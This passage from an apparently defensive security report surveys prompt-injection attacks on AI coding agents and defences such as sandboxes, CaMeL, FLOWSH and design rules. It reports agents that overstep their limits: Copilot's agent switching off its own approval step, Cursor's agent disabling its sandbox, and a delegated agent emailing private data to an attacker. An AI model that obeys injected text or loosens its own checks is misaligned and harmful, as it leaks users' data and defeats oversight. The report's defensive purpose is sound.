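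The argument doesn't apply to harm that occurs before the user answers the trust prompt. OpenAI and VS Code's developers issued CVEs for such flaws, which makes xAI's "informative" label for Grok Build hard to defend.

The label matters in practice because users learn from a CVE that they need to update, and company security teams use CVE records to find which of their tools are affected. Without one, even a fixed flaw may go unnoticed. Paddo read Claude Code's release notes from the relevant versions onwards and found no mention of the Git fixes. A company can also improve a feature without accepting that it was flawed, as Microsoft did when it replaced the dialog Imms had defended.

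## How to design tools so that chains cannot complete

Once a developer has trusted a folder, Restricted Mode no longer helps. It is then safest for designers to assume that the model will do whatever the attacker wants, and that the software around it has to stop the attack.

### Sandboxing files and network access

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program while it runs. It blocks a forbidden action when the program attempts it, so it does not depend on predicting a command's effects from its text, as an approval rule does.

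Anthropic built file isolation and network isolation into Claude Code's sandbox. File isolation stops a misled agent from changing sensitive system files, and network isolation stops it from sending data to unapproved servers. Both are needed, because an agent with open network access could send out any keys it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere could alter the system to regain network access.

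Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it doesn't run on native Windows. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. No websites are approved at first. By default, commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, so users have to list the files they want to protect. They can also have Claude Code give commands a placeholder instead of a real access key. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real key only in requests to approved servers, so an attacker gains nothing by stealing the placeholder.

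Codex is stricter about the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says network access is off by default and a sandbox typically limits the agent to the current workspace. In the cloud version, the agent works in an isolated container with no access to the user's computer. A setup phase can use the network to install the project's dependencies before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example of finer limits, under which the agent can edit the project but can't read its .env files or contact unlisted sites.

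Sandboxing also reduces the number of approval prompts, because the user no longer has to judge each harmless command. OpenAI says that in its own use of Codex, routine work inside the sandbox goes ahead, and riskier actions, such as leaving the sandbox, stop for review.

The sandbox's biggest weakness is incomplete coverage. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. A developer who wants one boundary around everything has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

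Sandboxes also stop some tools from working. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work, most database clients can't connect, and on macOS, Git can't use SSH, a common way to log in to servers. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. Anthropic warns that if an exempted command depends on a file in the project, Claude can edit that file and then run the command outside the sandbox.

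When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may also ask to run it again without the sandbox. Usually the user or the classifier decides, but an existing allow rule can approve the retry silently. Cursor's agent turned off its sandbox in much the same way during the browser attack described earlier. Claude Code users can disable these retries. By default, the program continues without a sandbox if the sandbox fails to start, but users can make it exit instead.

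*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that programs outside a sandbox may act on files an agent has written inside it. A designer therefore has to consider which programs will read the agent's files as well as what the agent can do. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from writing to several places that other programs read, including VS Code's settings folder, Git hooks and the files a terminal runs when it opens. Such a list can't cover ordinary source code, so building and testing the project inside the same sandbox is more dependable.

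### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A sandbox limits where an agent can act, but not whose instructions the agent follows. If the user has approved GitHub, the agent can upload files there at the user's request or at an attacker's.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so each of their six patterns limits what the agent can do.

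The simplest pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions without seeing the results. Others make the model commit to a plan before it reads anything, or remove text from the prompt once it is no longer needed. Two of the patterns suit coding assistants particularly well.

The map-reduce pattern suits searches. Suppose a developer asks which files in an unfamiliar project check passwords. An ordinary agent would read many files into one prompt, and a hostile comment in any of them could redirect the agent. With map-reduce, the editor gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and can answer only yes or no. Ordinary software then collects the files marked yes. A hostile file can cause a wrong answer about itself, but it can't affect the answer for any other file or start a command. The editor should refer to the files by number until it shows the developer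 the list, because a file's name can contain instructions too.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, suits work with a stranger's code library. A quarantined model with no tools reads the library, so the model that plans and uses tools never has to. In the version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider safest for a coding agent, the quarantined model turns the library into a strictly formatted list of its functions. They suggest limiting each name to, say, 30 characters. If the format is strict enough, an instruction hidden in the library is unlikely to reach the planning model through this list.

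The planning model loses the explanations and examples that usually make a library easy to use. The pattern is therefore reasonable for calling a well-organised library but close to useless for finding out why its code fails. For a software engineering agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no design that was both safe and fully useful. They also note that approval prompts would miss some attacks, because a misled agent can put a harmful request in code that the developer later runs.

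### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, develops the dual LLM pattern into a complete system. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it combines two separated models with labels on data. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to email a test log to the maintainer named in the README:

1. The privileged model receives the developer's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the project. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
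2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It opens the README and stores the text without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, finds the maintainer's address in that text. The interpreter stores the address with a label saying that it came from the README.
4. The interpreter opens the log and stores it with a label saying who may read it.
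5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a security policy. The policy takes into account the tool, the address, the log and their labels, and either allows the call or refuses it.

A hostile README can't add a step that runs a command, because the plan was complete before the interpreter opened the file. It can still give the attacker's address as the maintainer's. The labels let a policy refuse to send a private log to an address from an untrusted file. But a legitimate request to send the log to the maintainer's real address, read from the same file, looks exactly the same, so the system has to refuse that too or ask the developer.

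The plan can also contain a branch, such as emailing the maintainer only if the README includes a request for bug reports. Untrusted text can then determine which branch the interpreter follows, though it can't create a new one. If the developer asks for a summary, a hostile file can also make the summary false.

CaMeL assumes that the system prompt is trustworthy. If an editor loads a stranger's prompt template into the system prompt, as Theia did, any malicious instructions in the template reach the privileged model before that model writes the plan. CaMeL's policies apply only to tool calls, so a chat panel that fetches images by itself would bypass them unless its designers treated displaying an answer as a tool call.

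*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends using CaMeL together with a sandbox. If a sandbox lets an agent send email, a misled agent can put private data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from. The sandbox still limits the damage from a poorly written policy.

### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, with attackers' instructions placed in the data that the tools return. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports that the original system achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks.

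Later comparisons agree that CaMeL stops nearly every attack, but they report a much higher cost. *Kairos* (2026) gives these results for one model:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | 14.4% | 86.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool use | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| Kairos | 1.3% | 84.6% |
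| CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |

The good result for Kairos comes from the paper that proposes it, so it needs outside confirmation. The result for CaMeL is similar to the one in *SecureClaw* (2026), another paper about a rival system. In that paper, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

Part of the gap from the original 77% probably comes from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that enforcing them halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed, but that some attacks succeeded without them. The choice of model also matters, because the privileged model has to write a program that handles a tool's results before it has seen any. This is hard for a weaker model, and harder still if the format of those results is undocumented.

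In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added that documentation and tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks shared among several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. If this trend continues, the design will become more practical as models improve.

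However, the benefit is becoming harder to measure. In another of their tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its score. *AutoDojo* (2026) instead generates attacks that adapt to the defence. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in that test, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models.

*The LLMbda Calculus* objects that CaMeL's labelling rules have no formal definition outside its Python code, which is hard to audit, and reports that labels sometimes spread unexpectedly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a screen, but a fake cookie banner could still mislead them.

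CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. For example, a company may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT detects it in advance and gives the model an example of what would go wrong, so the model can repair the plan. Because the check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

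Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious problem when agents work together. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database. The agent that read the database and the agent coordinating the work both treated the text as data. But the coordinator included the text in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private data to the attacker. Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. In their benchmark, this reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero and added little overhead. Coding assistants that delegate work to other agents need the same separation.

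None of these benchmarks consists mainly of programming. To fix a bug, a developer or coding agent reads the code, runs a test and uses the result to decide what to do next, so a plan made before reading anything is poorly suited to the work.

### Labels for shell commands

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL's data-labelling idea to the shell, the program that runs terminal commands. Its agent can read untrusted text and then decide what to do, but what it has read affects which actions the system allows.

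FLOWSH gives data two labels, one for whether it comes from a trusted source and another for who may read it. Data made from several sources gets the stricter label. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read something made from both:

{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

FLOWSH runs a command in a sandbox and records every file it opens and every server it contacts, so nobody has to predict what the command will do. It then combines the labels of those files and servers. It holds the command's file changes in a temporary layer. If the labels allow the changes, it applies them; otherwise, it asks the user. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. In the policy that Kim and colleagues tested, a request can go out if everything the agent and the command have read is trusted, or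 if the recipient is allowed to see all of it.

They compared FLOWSH with ordinary sandboxes, using GPT-6.2 Sol. To test the defences rather than the model, they gave the attacker complete control of the model's output as soon as hostile text reached it. These are the results with nobody available to approve anything:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Terminal tasks completed |
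|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 100% | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Typical sandbox, modelled on Claude Code's | 7.7% | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0% | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| FLOWSH | 0% | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The typical sandbox did well against an attacker this powerful. The attacker succeeded three times (7.7%), each time with the same attack, which wrote a VS Code task file. Anthropic now lists that file's folder among the places where sandboxed commands can't write, so Claude Code's own sandbox may block this attack.

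FLOWSH performs worst on work that combines untrusted text and private data, a combination for which Meta's Rule of Two also calls for caution. Without approval, it completed only 6 of 27 such runs. When it could ask a user for approval, it completed 21, with about two and a half requests per completed run.

Across all the office tasks, FLOWSH requested approval 1.2 times per completed task, while the sandbox that allowed everything needed 6.7 requests to be equally safe. Kim and colleagues simulated a perfect approver who never accepted an attack. Real people are much less reliable, and nobody has tested whether FLOWSH's more specific requests help them decide. But fewer requests should at least reduce approval fatigue.

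Tasks took 17% to 34% longer than in the sandbox that allowed everything, which seems acceptable for background work. FLOWSH is a research prototype for Linux. It ends every process a command has started when that command finishes, so a command can't leave a test server running.

### Rules that the disclosed flaws support

Developers can prevent many attack chains without adopting a new architecture. The flaws described in this report support five fairly simple rules.

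A workspace should be able to tighten safety settings but never loosen them. Theia's command chains needed a project setting that turned off tool confirmation. Claude Code now follows this rule in some places. A project can't turn off the sandbox's file isolation, but it can still name commands to run outside the sandbox unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory. Before version 2.1.285, a project could also restore unsandboxed retries that the user had disabled. Teams have legitimate reasons to run some commands outside the sandbox, but it is safer to allow this through settings that the user or the organisation controls.

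An agent should not be able to change its own permissions. In CVE-2025-53773, GitHub Copilot's agent could turn off its own approval step. Maloyan and Namiot report that Microsoft's August 2025 patch required the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly. OpenAI makes Codex's configuration folder read-only, and Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings even if the user has allowed edits to the folder containing them. The rule should also cover settings that can start a program or contact a server, because Kiro's second data leak depended on such a setting.

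A tool should never put untrusted text in its system prompt. Theia's prompt templates broke this rule, and so did Cline's issue-sorting agent, which inserted the title of each issue into its developers' instructions. An editor can still support shared templates if users have to read a template and copy it into their own settings, so that later changes to the project's copy have no effect. Rule files are a harder case because teams want the agent to obey them. An editor could at least show the user an unfamiliar rule file before sending it to the model.

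Displaying content counts as network access because it can send data out. Theia's chat panel could do this by displaying an image, and VS Code's simple built-in browser could do it by opening a page. Blocking remote images deals with the most common case, but it is better to send every request, including those for diagrams, schemas and previews, through one component that applies the user's network rules.

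Tools should check an action at the point where it happens. VS Code's "keep" button appeared too late to prevent an edit. GitHub also found that the editor's web page tool relied on a list of trusted sites designed for a different feature, and fixed this by separating the two. Liu and colleagues report that in Cursor before version 2.3, the check on terminal commands missed those built into the shell, even when the user had allowed no commands. FLOWSH avoids this kind of mistake by checking what a command changes.

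### Reviewing combinations

These rules cover known mistakes, but a new feature can create a combination that nobody has considered. A reviewer can find such combinations by making a table that pairs every place where outside text reaches the model with every feature that could send data out or run a command. For each pair, the reviewer assumes that the model obeys the attacker and names the check that would stop the harm. A pair is still vulnerable if its only protection is that the model would probably refuse.

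GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code is a useful example because researchers have disclosed these flaws and the developers have fixed them. In early 2024 the table could have had a single pair, text in a source file and an image in the answer. GitHub closed it that June. By 2025, agent mode could also read GitHub issues, fetch web pages, open a browser and edit files. A review before that year's fixes would have looked like this:

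| Possible harm | Hostile text in a source file | Hostile text in an issue | Check that closes the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image sends data out | Closed | Closed | The editor doesn't load images from untrusted sites |
| The web page tool sends data out | Open | Open | The user approves each new address |
| The built-in browser sends data out | Open | Open | The user approves each new address |
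| A configuration edit leads to a command | Open | Open | The user approves edits to sensitive files |

The new features increased the number of pairs of entry point and outcome from one to eight, and six of these were open. Researchers demonstrated four of the six. The other two were open for the same reason, because neither the web page tool nor the browser checked where the agent's instructions came from. The image row stayed closed when issues became a new entry point, since that fix didn't depend on the source of the text either. This is a good reason to fix outcomes first, since one approval step closes a whole row, while a company can't easily stop an agent from reading source files.

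A table of pairs can miss a third part, such as Theia's confirmation setting, so the reviewer should write down who can turn off each check and which checks depend on a person reading a prompt. If the workspace or the agent can turn off a check, the row is still open.

Developers need to repeat the review whenever they add a tool, load a new kind of file automatically, display a new format or change a default. They also need to repeat it when an existing feature starts using data in a new way. A review of Kiro's editing tool alone, for example, would not have found its second data leak.

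An editor's developers can't review the MCP servers that users add later, but they can limit what the local ones do by running them inside the sandbox. Claude Code currently runs local servers outside it, with the user's full access.
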